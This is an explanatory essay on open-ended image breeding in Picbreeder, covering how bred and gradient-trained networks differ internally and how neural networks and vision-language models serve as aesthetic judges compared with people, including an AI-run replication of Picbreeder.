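Comparing 1,110 images with 4.5 million is unfair because it leaves out everything else that people bred on the site. In total, users went through more than 140,000 generations, or about 2.1 million images. That is nearly half as many as in one failed run, and it produced thousands of published images, including the skull.

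Woolley and Stanley accept much of this. They say that breeding the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible for a person too. They reply that a search should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can produce the same thing twice. That is a reasonable standard for open-ended search, but their experiment did not measure it. They would have needed the same people to judge how many interesting images each kind of selector produced. Hindsight is also a less convincing excuse for the easiest targets. Simple can be drawn with five connections, but six of the 20 runs missed it.

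Pixel matching is also a poor substitute for a person's taste. Someone hoping for a face might keep an oval with two dark spots even if every pixel was in the wrong place. A model judge could do the same, and if it is asked which image is most interesting, it has no target image to match. The experiment is therefore evidence against selecting by distance from a particular result, but it provides little evidence about selectors with broad tastes. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tests such selectors more directly by replacing Picbreeder's users with vision-language models.

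A search can keep stepping stones without giving up its objective. Quality-diversity search still scores candidates, but its niches let unusual ones with low scores survive. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) cites experiments, many of them with robots, in which the best solution found this way beat the best from searches that looked only for the highest score. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020), a quality-diversity method likewise found a robot that moved better than those found by the other two algorithms tested. If the same holds for pictures, the harm comes from discarding everything that scores badly, and the score itself may be useful.

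Some searches do reach these images by optimizing for resemblance. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained networks to copy a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce the error. The copies were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

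When Kumar and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of the original skull network but randomised its weights, all three training attempts got stuck. Training succeeded after they converted the wiring into regular, fully connected layers, which can perform the same computation but have many more weights to adjust. Woolley and Stanley's failures are therefore partly due to how their algorithm changes networks, and do not show that every search with a target would miss the skull.

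### Same picture, different network

Kumar and colleagues were more interested in the copies' internal structure. Each node in these networks has a value at every pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture. In the network for the skull that people bred, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different nodes correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the nodes show an irregular patchwork, and the left and right halves match only in the final output.

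They call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes a single idea, such as the shape shared by both halves of the face, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because parts that should be independent interfere with each other. The ideal is the opposite, a unified factored representation, in which each idea appears once and can vary without changing the others.

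Changing a single weight shows the difference. Some weights in the bred skull widen its mouth or make it wink, and one weight in the bred apple swings the stem around. Changing weights in the trained skull only distorts it. Mutations also change weights, so the trained skull would presumably be a much worse image to branch from, even though a user looking at the gallery could not tell the two skulls apart.

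Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains this. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, before any image resembled a skull, and later images inherited it. They suggest that people helped by choosing regular patterns early, partly because people tend to find regularity beautiful. If they are right, Picbreeder's users were selecting networks that were good to build on without looking at the networks. A model judge might match people's choices among finished pictures but not choose regular patterns among the crude early ones.

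This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate it, because the bred networks differed from the trained ones in having human selectors, no fixed target, random mutations and a structure that grew over time. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the absence of a target matters more than the algorithm, but they say that the causes are not yet well understood. They cite the bloated networks from the re-evolution experiment as a hint. They examine only three images in depth, and to support a wider pattern they cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that orderly structure was common in Picbreeder's networks.

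The trained skull network still seemed disordered when Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of nodes and changed many weights at once in random directions. These tests address the possible objection that the trained networks are just as orderly but that looking at single nodes hides it.

Later work suggests that gradient descent can do better than this. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed nodes that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and retrained what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its nodes became visibly more symmetric. They also measured the share of weights they could change slightly while a vision-language model still recognised the object. Three standard ways of shrinking a network to the same size scored zero on this measure, while theirs scored above zero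 on all three Picbreeder images. The score peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed between images, and fell quickly with more or fewer layers.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training goal instead. Two of the authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the 2025 paper. They trained a second, small network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first. The first network then had to minimise

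error in the picture + λ × error in the reconstruction

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Irregular activity is hard to compress, so this favours regular nodes. The resulting butterfly networks were more symmetric inside than those from ordinary training, though not on every attempt, and they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

Sheppard and colleagues also found signs that regularity helps learning. With the best version of their method, a small network similar to a language model needed only about one-twelfth as much training before it could solve unseen problems in a standard arithmetic task.

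These results weaken the case that orderly networks require an open-ended search, let alone human selectors, but they do not yet show that the improved networks are as good to breed from as Picbreeder's. For the butterfly, Sheppard and colleagues report mainly how the nodes look. A better test would be to give users both versions and compare what they can make from each.

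## How a model is made to judge, and how well it agrees with people

The idea of replacing the human selector with a neural network is nearly as old as interactive evolution. *Evolutionary Music* (Biles, 2004) dates evolutionary music to 1991 and lists a system from that year, NEUROGEN, whose fitness function consisted of neural networks. The early judges learned from small sets of examples, often one user's choices, and most of them worked badly. Current model judges are trained in advance on enormous collections of images and text, and the user describes in words what to look for. They agree with people much better on average, though that agreement is weaker about which candidates are the best.

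### Learning one person's taste

Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, set out to automate Karl Sims's 1991 method, in which users bred complex images from simple random shapes. They recorded which images a user selected in ordinary interactive sessions, trained networks to predict those selections, and then used the networks to make the selections. They tried five network architectures.

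Norton, Heath and Ventura report in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist* that neural networks trained on users' selections had minimal success because they took every pixel as input but had few selections to learn from. A 100-by-100-pixel picture has 10,000 brightness values, while a user who picks two pictures in each of 20 generations supplies only 40 positive examples. A vast number of rules would fit those 40 pictures perfectly, and most of these rules have nothing to do with the user's taste.

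Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) describe a similar experience with GenJam, a program that improvises jazz solos, in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*. GenJam breeds short musical ideas while a human mentor listens and gives feedback. The researchers hoped a neural network could take over some of the listening, so they trained one on populations that mentors had already bred. They say in their summary that the approach failed.

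In the later tutorial, Biles says neural networks seldom work as judges of music because they rarely generalise beyond their examples, the features they receive miss the essence of the music, and they ignore context. GenJam keeps single bars in one population and phrases, each a list of four bars, in another. Context matters because the same bar can close one phrase and open the next, so a network that scores bars in isolation can't learn why a bar sounded good in one place and bad in another.

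Biles eventually removed the judge from GenJam. The autonomous version starts from licks (short stock phrases) in a published collection and varies them only in musically sensible ways, so almost anything it produces is acceptable and a judge matters less. The drawback is presumably that the results stay close to the original licks.

Johanson and Poli (1998) got further with *GP-Music*. Users rated 200 short melodies, 20 per generation for ten generations. Johanson and Poli trained a network on these ratings and let it judge up to 25,000 melodies, with at most 500 per generation for 50 generations. The best melodies from these runs were pleasant but generally not as nice as those that people had bred. Having up to 125 times as many candidates did not make up for the weaker judge, even though the task was simple. Biles comments that "even toy domains are tricky", noting that the melodies were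 short and played one note at a time, with every note the same length.

Some researchers trained their judges on admired work instead of a user's choices. Spector and Alpern (1995) evolved programs that respond to a musical phrase, as jazz players do when they trade solos. Spector describes the judge as a three-layer network trained on a small set of Charlie Parker melodies. Music that scored highly with this judge did not appeal artistically to one of the two researchers. Biles reports that combining the network with rules from jazz theory worked best.

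These failures may mean that the judges had not learned enough, but *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art* suggests a second problem. The researchers found the pair of aesthetic measures that best explained each user's selections, then used that pair to evolve new images automatically. The users rarely liked the results. The researchers conclude that they need more accurate measures. Maximising the measures probably also led the search to images unlike any the user had been shown, where the measures may no longer have matched the user's taste.

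### Judging by category

Norton and colleagues' program, DARCI, alters a photograph to fit adjectives that the user supplies, such as "happy" or "gloomy". It evolves lists of image filters, and a separate network for each adjective meaning judges the results. Norton and colleagues trained the networks on website visitors' descriptions of pictures rather than on any one person's taste. DARCI had 211 of these networks, with an average of just over 33 positive examples each. Each network received 102 measurements of colour, light, texture and shape instead of raw pixels, which made such small sets of examples more workable.

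A picture's fitness in DARCI is

fitness = ½A + ½I

where A is the average output of the networks for the requested adjectives. I is a measure of interest, which is highest when between 20 and 57 of the 102 measurements stay close to those of the original photograph. A picture loses points if it changes too little or too much. Without this second term, the program could satisfy "gloomy" by turning every photograph into the same dark rectangle.

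With DARCI, a user can state an aim in words without rating anything. But each new word needs its own network and examples, and the networks represent a shared idea of what "gloomy" looks like, which may not be what a particular user finds good.

The judge can also change during the search. In *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, Machado, Romero and Manaris trained a network to distinguish images made by their evolutionary art program from famous paintings. The program then had to evolve images that the network would not classify as the program's own. After each run, they added the new images to the network's examples of the program's work and retrained it. Norton and colleagues report that twelve rounds of this changed the program's style dramatically. But the network rewarded difference from the program's earlier work, so the new style was not necessarily an improvement.

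By the mid-2010s, image classifiers (networks that sort pictures into categories) had become good enough to serve as judges without any training by the user. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Innovation Engines*, proposed using one to extend novelty search. They wanted to reward new kinds of pictures, since one field of random dots can differ from another in every pixel without being any more interesting. Their classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it judged pictures drawn by the same kind of network as Picbreeder's.

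The method is a variant of MAP-Elites with one cell for each of the classifier's 1,000 categories. Each cell holds the picture that the classifier has most confidently assigned to that category so far, and a new picture can take over several cells at once. A picture descended from the best lampshade might be the best mushroom so far, and the search can continue from there. The archive keeps such stepping stones without anyone having to recognise them, much as Picbreeder's gallery did.

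Useful features are hard to choose for pictures. The classifier supplies them, but its list of 1,000 categories is fixed, so a picture gets no credit for being unlike all of them. Confidence also measures how recognisable a picture is to the classifier, not how good the picture is. The same three researchers had already shown in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) that a classifier can be highly confident about pictures that people cannot recognise.

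### Scoring a picture against words

The categories no longer have to be fixed in advance. CLIP, a vision-language model released in 2021, turns images and texts into embeddings in the same space, so a user can write any description and measure how well a picture fits it. If x is the embedding of the picture and t that of the text, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (x · t) / (|x| |t|)

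The dot product x · t multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves only their directions, so s is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A search for "a good design" keeps the pictures with the highest s. This takes very little compute because the program embeds the text only once.

A single phrase can be ambiguous, however. A "rich" picture might show wealth or might contain a lot of detail. CLIP-IQA, a method for assessing image quality, therefore uses two opposed prompts, such as "good picture" and "bad picture". It calculates the similarity of the image to each, s₁ and s₂, and combines them with the softmax function:

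score = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

The score lies between 0 and 1 and is above one half if the picture is closer to the positive prompt. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s₁) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))), so the score depends only on the difference between the two similarities, and anything that raises both equally cancels out. The user's two prompts therefore define a direction in the embedding space, and CLIP-IQA ranks pictures by how far they lie along it.

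Krol and McCormack (2026), in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, give the formula in this form and report scores of 0.86 for a messy drawing and 0.84 for a better one. Taken literally, the formula would require the two cosines to differ by 1.8 for a score of 0.86, when the largest possible difference is 2. CLIP normally multiplies its cosines by about 100 before applying the softmax, which does not change the order of the pictures but makes tiny differences look large. If Krol and McCormack used this factor, the cosine differences behind the two scores were about 0.018 and 0.017.

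### Comparing pictures in pairs

The alternative is to use a VLM that answers in text and ask it which of two pictures is better. Many psychologists think that people judge feelings and preferences more reliably by comparison than on a scale, so a model trained on human writing might do better this way too. Krol and McCormack used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, and turned its answers into a ranking:

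1. The program gives the model two pictures and a prompt that states the criteria.
2. The model writes one sentence describing each picture and one sentence of reasoning.
3. It then gives a single digit, 1 or 2 for the better picture or 3 for a draw. Without the option of a draw, the model sometimes reasoned in circles when neither picture was clearly better.
4. The program repeats this for other pairs and feeds the results into Glicko, a rating system for competitive games, which treats each comparison as a match.

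Glicko gives every picture a rating r and a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain that rating is. Before a match against a picture rated r′, the expected result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(r − r′)/400))

where g is close to 1 if the opponent's rating is well established and smaller if it is uncertain. A picture gains points if it does better than expected and loses points if it does worse. With the usual starting values of 1500 for the rating and 350 for the deviation, a newcomer that beats another newcomer rises to about 1662, and its deviation falls to about 290. A picture with the same rating but a deviation of only 50 would gain about five points from the same win, because one more match says little about a picture that has already played many.

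The model compares each picture with many others, so a single wrong answer has little effect on the picture's final position, whereas CLIP-IQA gives each picture only one score. Repeated comparisons protect against random errors but not against a consistent bias. If the model favours darker drawings in every comparison, those drawings will rank too high, and more comparisons will only make that ranking more certain.

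The main drawback of comparing pictures in pairs is the time it takes. A population of N pictures has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 pictures. On a high-end graphics card, Krol and McCormack's model took about 16 minutes to compare them all, while CLIP-IQA ranked the same pictures in under a second. The difference is smaller in a search, because their default population of 26 has only 325 pairs, which would take about a minute per generation at the same speed.

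### One artist's ranking of 100 drawings

Krol and McCormack tested both methods on a program that a professional artist had written and used for exhibited work. The program imitates a harmonograph, a nineteenth-century device that draws looping patterns with swinging pendulums, and has 17 adjustable parameters. Its drawings are abstract, so they are a demanding test for models trained mostly on pictures of recognisable things.

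The artist made 1,500 pairwise comparisons among 100 drawings, and Glicko turned the results into a ranking. That is several times as many judgements as people usually make in a session of interactive evolution. The set mixed random drawings with hand-picked ones, because random settings mostly gave poor results. The artist prompted the VLM to judge as an experienced art critic. CLIP-IQA used the prompts "good design" and "bad design", which had given the best-looking results in trials.

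The table shows how well several judges matched the artist. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Krol and McCormack measured agreement on the top-ranked drawings with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of drawings in both top groups by the number in either. If two groups of k drawings share m, the index is m / (2k − m). An index of 0.29 for the top 20 means nine shared drawings, since 9/31 ≈ 0.29. The table gives this overlap as the number of shared drawings.

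| Judge | Rank correlation | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 10 | Shared in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal dimension | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Structural complexity | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| VLM in pairs, no reasoning | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| VLM in pairs, "thinking" version | 0.76 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.79 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| VLM in pairs, with reasoning | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Random order (expected) | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

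Both methods did far better than the complexity formulas that researchers had used earlier to approximate taste. Asking the VLM to describe the pictures and give a reason before choosing raised its correlation from 0.64 to 0.80. The "thinking" version, which reasons at greater length, took 45 minutes and did slightly worse overall. When the program made only half of the comparisons, the correlation fell only to 0.79, and with a tenth of them it fell to 0.75.

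Krol and McCormack also report Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on the order of each pair of items. It was 0.60 for the VLM with reasoning, which means that, ignoring ties, the model and the artist ordered about 80% of pairs the same way.

### Agreement on average and agreement at the top

Despite the correlation of 0.80, neither CLIP-IQA nor the VLM put any of the artist's five favourite drawings in its own top five. Each put only one of the artist's top ten in its own top ten, which is what a random ranking would achieve on average. If the agreement had been equally good throughout the ranking, a correlation of 0.80 would typically give two or three shared drawings in the top five, about six in the top ten and 13 in the top 20.

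A judge that separated the better 50 drawings from the worse 50 but ordered each half at random would have an expected rank correlation of 0.75 with the artist. On average, it would share 0.5 drawings with the artist's top five, two with the top ten and eight with the top 20. The real judges shared none, one and nine, so they did about as well at the top as this hypothetical judge. Their high correlations may largely reflect telling structured drawings from messy ones, which was probably the easiest distinction in a set deliberately chosen to include both.

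This ability is useful at the start of a search. Krol and McCormack's program picks parents by tournament, drawing a small group at random and letting the best-ranked member breed. With a group of three, the winner comes from the better half of the population about seven times in eight. A judge that can only separate good from bad will therefore improve a random population quickly.

Once the messy drawings are gone, the judge becomes less useful, because every remaining choice is between drawings that would have been near the top of the original set, where the judges agreed least with the artist. The population can evolve in a direction the artist never chose, even though every drawing in it is good and the judge's scores keep rising. The program can also carry its top-ranked drawings into the next generation, which gives the judge's favourites even more weight.

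The overall correlation is the wrong figure for choosing a selector. A better test would measure agreement only among the drawings that the artist likes. Repeating the test on drawings from the later generations of a search would also help, because the judge will have to tell those drawings apart.

These figures come from one artist and one set of drawings, and the top five is a small sample. A random ranking's top five would share no drawings with the artist's 77% of the time. The weak results for the top ten and top 20 make it less likely that the lack of overlap was due to chance, but they come from the same two rankings, so they are not independent evidence.

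### How well people agree

A person would not score 1.00 on this test either. Each drawing appeared in an average of 30 of the artist's comparisons, and the artist may have answered differently on another day. If the artist ranked the drawings again and the two rankings correlated at 0.85, a judge that perfectly matched the artist's settled preferences would be expected to correlate with either ranking at only about √0.85, or 0.92. The model's errors would then account for the gap between 0.80 and 0.92, and the artist's inconsistency would account for the gap between 0.92 and 1.00. Inconsistency probably affects the top of the ranking most, because a small change of mind can reorder several drawings that the artist likes almost equally.

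Without a second ranking by the artist, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement this explains. The models' failure to pick any of the artist's top five drawings would count heavily against the models if the artist's two rankings shared four of their top five, but much less if they shared only one.

It would also be useful to measure how closely a second artist agrees with the first. If a colleague who knew the program well matched the first artist at 0.70, the VLM would be a better stand-in for the first artist than the colleague, at least on average. Krol and McCormack chose pairwise comparison partly because earlier work had found that VLMs' comparisons align with people's on general vision-language tests. But a model can agree with people in general by learning what most people like, which may differ from what one artist likes. The artist found both models too general and not tailored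 to their own aesthetic.

The early networks had the opposite weakness, since they learned from one person but had too little data. An obvious way to combine the two approaches is to train a small network on one user's choices with embeddings as its input, since an embedding already describes much of what is in a picture in a few hundred numbers. Krol and McCormack also call for ways to adapt these models to an artist from small amounts of data.

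### Steering the search with words

The two methods differed much more than their nearly equal correlations suggest when the artist used them to breed new drawings. Changing the prompts for CLIP-IQA seemed to make little difference. The pair "insect-like form" and "not insect-like form" produced nothing that resembled an insect, and the results were hard to tell from those for "good design" and "bad design". The wording may be part of the reason, because both prompts mention insects and models like CLIP handle negation poorly. The two prompts' embeddings therefore probably lie close together, and the direction between them may have little to do with insects. A pair such as "insect" and "building" might have worked better.

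The artist felt more in control with the VLM and found several designs that could be useful in their work. But more specific prompts did not reliably help. The general art-critic prompt gave better results than prompts asking for an insect, a bird or a tree, even though the program can draw rough versions of all three. A prompt asking for butterflies did produce drawings that looked like butterflies. The artist may have thought they were worse drawings, which would be a reason to judge a picture's quality separately from its fit to the prompt.

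The artist also noticed that, after several generations, searches with the VLM often moved towards drawings that were too dark and dense. Telling the model to avoid dense designs did not fully solve this. One prompt includes an instruction to rank dark blobs lower and a request for intricate patterns, but adding more lines makes a drawing both more intricate and darker.

The drawing program could also contribute, if random changes to its parameters add lines more often than they remove them. A run with randomly chosen parents, like the one Secretan and colleagues made for Picbreeder, would show how dark the drawings become without a judge. The VLM seems the more likely cause, because the artist did not report the same problem with CLIP-IQA, which selected from the same program's drawings. A test on 100 fixed drawings could not have revealed the problem, because a slight preference may only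 show once it has built up over generations.

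## Picbreeder repeated with AI models choosing the images

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, by Sam Earle and five colleagues, tests model judges in much longer searches. They rebuilt Picbreeder and had a vision-language model, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, make every decision that users once made: which published image to branch from, which variants to breed, what to publish and how to rate it. The model bred recognisable images but kept returning to the same few kinds. Some changes to the set-up made its archives more varied, but the change that increased variety most also filled 10–20% of the archive with patterns that look like noise.

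### How an agent breeds images

An agent here is a fresh copy of the model that handles one session and remembers nothing from earlier ones.

1. The agent sees 100 published images, 20 from each of five groups: the highest rated overall, the highest rated of the 100 newest, the most branched, the newest, and a random draw. It branches from one of them or starts from random networks.
2. The agent breeds from screens of 15 images, with the same controls over mutation and colour as Picbreeder's users had. Each new screen includes exact copies of the parents.
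3. After 20 generations, the agent has to publish one image and give it a title.
4. After every five publications, another fresh copy of the model rates a sample of the archive from 1 to 5. Ratings start once the archive holds 100 images.

Ten agents work in parallel on one shared archive. By default, an agent sees the current screen and the previous one. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, so its agents looked at about 600,000 images. Earle and colleagues repeated each condition with six random seeds. A run long enough to match the size of the human archive, with full memory of each session, costs about $10,000, and the project spent about $150,000 on calls to Gemini.

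The comparison data are records of 9,758 images that people published, including each image's ancestry. The records are in order of publication, so an archive from the model can be compared with a human archive of the same size.

The agents in the AI version had a broad goal that Picbreeder's users did not, which matters for the stepping-stone argument. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, describes the agents as having no target image and no explicit definition of progress. They had no target image, but every agent's instructions include the sentence "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". This goal is less restrictive than matching a particular skull.

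The drawing networks may also differ. Earle and colleagues list four functions for the hidden nodes (sigmoid, sine, cosine and identity) and do not mention the bell curve, which made some of the original images symmetrical. Cosine is symmetrical too, so this difference probably matters less than the stated goal.

### Four ways to score an archive

Semantic recall measures how well an archive covers a list of ordinary things. The list has 1,824 nouns from THINGS, a dataset of object categories. An embedding model places nouns and images in the same space, and s(i, c) is the similarity between image i and noun c:

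semantic recall = average over all nouns c of [ the largest s(i, c) over all images i ]

Higher scores are better, although the paper describes the score as a sum of distances, which would make lower values better. The published numbers only make sense as similarities, because people score higher than random choice, the paper marks the highest values as best, and a companion score in the appendix is explicitly an average of best similarities.

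Visual coverage measures how widely the images are spread. The program starts from a random image and repeatedly adds the image that lies farthest from those already chosen, until it has 100. The score is the distance from the worst-covered image in the archive to its nearest chosen image:

r = max over images x of [ min over chosen images c of dist(x, c) ]

Semantic coverage applies the same procedure to image captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each image, another Google model turns the captions into embeddings, and the program computes r for the embeddings.

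Tree balance measures how evenly each image's descendants are divided among the branches below it in the family tree of published images. It is low if most later images descend from a few favourites. Higher balance is not always better, because branching at random gives the most balanced tree.

| Condition | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
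| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| All choices random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Default agent | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 5% of selections random | 0.086 | 0.619 | 0.702 | 0.246 |
| 25% random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 50% random | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 | 0.260 |
| 75% random | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| 100% random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| No earlier turns in memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
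| 2 earlier turns | 0.083 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.339 |
| 10 earlier turns | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Whole session, plus novelty prompt | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The standard error for semantic recall is about 0.001 in nearly every condition. For the two coverage scores it is mostly below 0.01.

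The default agent closes seven-ninths of the gap in recall between random choice and people, so the model clearly steers the search towards recognisable objects. But on both measures of coverage it only matches random choice and falls well below people. Its archives contain dozens of trivial variations on the same form, with foxes and fishbones especially common. The low tree balance is consistent with this repetition, because agents kept branching from the same images and seldom started from scratch.

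### Random selections

Earle and colleagues suspected that models choose on a whim less often than people do, so they replaced a share of each agent's selections with random actions. Usually the program bred from a random image in the current generation, and sometimes it changed the mutation settings or switched to colour.

When a quarter of selections were random (about five per session), both kinds of coverage rose by clearly more than the standard error, and recall did not fall. Higher rates added little or no variety and made the images less sharp. When every selection was random, the model still decided where to branch, and the archive still had a few recognisable forms. Its recall was 0.082, compared with 0.080 for purely random choice, and this difference is too small to show on its own that the model's branching had an effect.

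Noise had much less effect on the family tree. At the 25% rate, tree balance was 0.249, compared with 0.235 without noise and 0.363 for people. Even when the archive contained more varied images, the agents repeatedly branched from their favourites. Random selections within a session cannot correct this, because the agent chooses which image to branch from before those selections begin.

### Longer memory

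An agent that sees only the current screen cannot tell that it has just made the same choice several times. Such agents published so many duplicates that their archives were much less varied than archives built by random choice. Showing them one earlier turn largely solved this problem.

More memory than that mostly made the results worse. With two earlier turns, recall and both kinds of coverage fell. With ten, recall was no better than for random images, and visual coverage was the lowest in the experiment. Several of these runs filled with almost photographic views of soda-can lids, which hardly appeared in any other condition. On the project's website, also called *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a leaderboard from one run consists entirely of can lids with titles such as "Pop Top" and "Photorealistic Can Top", all rated 5.00 on average.

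Earle and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long record of its own reasons starts to agree with itself and pursues whatever it first decided on. This is a plausible guess, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the copies of the model that rated the can lids gave them top marks without any memory of the sessions. The display could then spread the habit from one session to the next, since 60 of the 100 images a new agent sees are selected because earlier agents rated them highly or branched from them often.

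The condition with full memory is hard to interpret because it changed three things at once. The agent remembered all 20 generations, it could still see the sample of the archive when it chose what to publish, and its instructions had an extra paragraph. This paragraph told it to identify the most similar image in the archive, explain how its own differed, and avoid anything redundant or boring. Coverage recovered from its low point at ten turns, but the extra instructions alone could explain that. Earle and colleagues say variety peaked in this condition, but they report lower visual coverage than for the default agent (0.595 against 0.614) and practically equal semantic coverage.

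A fair test of memory would use the same instructions at every length. Another useful test would give the default agent the extra paragraph, which might bring the benefit at much lower cost.

### A thousand personalities

Picbreeder had many users with different tastes, while every agent in the default condition is the same model with the same instructions. To imitate this variety, Earle and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,000 personality traits. One is to act like a bored teenager trying to break the system, and another is to look for the visual equivalent of the smell of cinnamon. Each session begins with a trait drawn at random from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000.

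Using ten traits did little except make the tree more balanced. Each trait applied to about 200 sessions, and the agents seem to have kept to separate parts of the archive. One agent looking for the dry red of terracotta clay left a large block of nearly identical reddish squares.

With 100 traits, recall equalled the human figure and visual coverage rose to 0.659. With 1,000 traits, visual coverage reached 0.665, still below the human figure of 0.681, and semantic coverage reached 0.734, above the human figure of 0.730 by less than the standard error.

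Earle and colleagues think large pools help because agents have to work with material they would not have chosen. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose the 100 images on display are representative of the archive. With ten traits, about ten of the images come from sessions with the agent's own trait. With 1,000 traits, each has only about two sessions per run, so nine times out of ten the display contains nothing bred under the agent's trait. The agent then has to start from an image that suited someone else, as Picbreeder's users often did.

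But between 10% and 20% of the images in the archives with 1,000 traits were noise, meaning fine-grained, usually grey patterns that did not resemble anything. Such images were almost absent from the other conditions. Some traits encourage agents to choose them, such as "You are drawn to the aesthetic of bad analog TV reception". Other traits involve qualities so abstract, such as jealousy, that a model playing the part could claim to find them in almost any texture, including a dense pattern of ripples.

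Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to images that fool a classifier. They also suggest that a single pattern may satisfy several agents that each read something different into it. One could check this by captioning the same pattern many times. If the captions kept changing, the meaning would come from the model, not the picture.

Prompted personalities can produce variety that people notice. *FocusGen* (2026) describes a design tool in which simulated people with different backgrounds guide an image generator. Compared with a single generic critic, these personas increased the average distance between image embeddings by 58%, and human participants also saw more variety. The images presumably stayed legible whatever the personas asked for, because the generator had learned from real pictures. Picbreeder's networks can draw noise as easily as objects, so a selector with odd tastes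 can more easily lead the search to illegible images.

### Other models did worse

Gemini 2.5 Pro had significantly higher recall than any other model tested. Its successor, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, was more prone to fixations and often filled the archive with mushroom-like forms. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite drifted towards fine-grained noise, and two Qwen3-VL models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, collapsed completely into noise. A mixed group, in which each agent ran on a randomly assigned Gemini model, also did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so mixing models is not an easy substitute for mixing personalities.

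The collapse of the smaller Qwen model is striking because Krol and McCormack's pairwise judge was a model of the same family and size, and its ranking of 100 drawings correlated at 0.80 with the artist's. Their judge, however, compared two pictures at a time and described both before choosing, whereas the Picbreeder model had to choose from a numbered grid of 15 while following long instructions. Even so, a good score on a fixed set of pictures does not guarantee that a model can run a search.

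The Gemini 3 Pro result also suggests that a generally more capable model isn't necessarily a better selector. But this is only one comparison within one model family, and the instructions had probably been refined for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Two cars

People and the model both bred a car, and Earle and colleagues compare the published images along the two lines of descent. The human line goes from a face to an eye, a frog and finally a car. The model titled the images in its line, in order, Chrome Bird, Driver's Seat, Dashboard View, Vintage Chrome, Chrome Insignia, Vintage Hood Ornament, Chrome Roadster, Chrome Speedster and Chrome Streamliner. From the second image onwards, nearly everything relates to cars or chrome.

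Earle and colleagues conclude that people take bigger leaps. Sakana AI adds that people seem better at recognising a lucky accident and developing it into something else, while agents notice interesting patterns but get stuck on them. The cars illustrate this well, but they are two hand-picked lineages out of thousands.

Session length further complicates the comparison. People decided when to publish, and their longest session ran for 765 generations, while agents always published after 20 generations. One step in a human lineage may therefore contain hundreds of generations, and the intermediate images that would make a leap look gradual may never have been published.

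The researchers fixed the length because, in early trials, agents that could publish at any time published small variations in quick succession, even after a warning not to. By hiding this weakness, the fixed length probably made the model look better. But it also kept agents from continuing with a promising image and forced them to publish when they had nothing finished, which probably hurt the model's results, so the net effect is unknown.

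The experiment also bears on whether orderly networks need human selectors. One of the model's archives contained a skull, rougher than the famous one from Picbreeder. Changing single weights in its network altered the picture smoothly and mostly left it looking like a skull, whereas the same kind of change makes the skull that Kumar and colleagues trained by gradient descent lose its shape. Some single weights in the human-bred network open the mouth or close an eye, but none did in this one. The result is a promising sign that selection by a model can produce networks worth building on. But it is only one network, and it may be orderly because its structure evolved gradually, regardless of who selected the images.

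### Why the scores can match when the archives do not

With 1,000 personalities, the model's scores come close to the human ones. Earle and colleagues still think the human archive looks more varied and more evocative, with sharper images. The scores and their impression can both be right, because the measures leave out most of what is in an archive.

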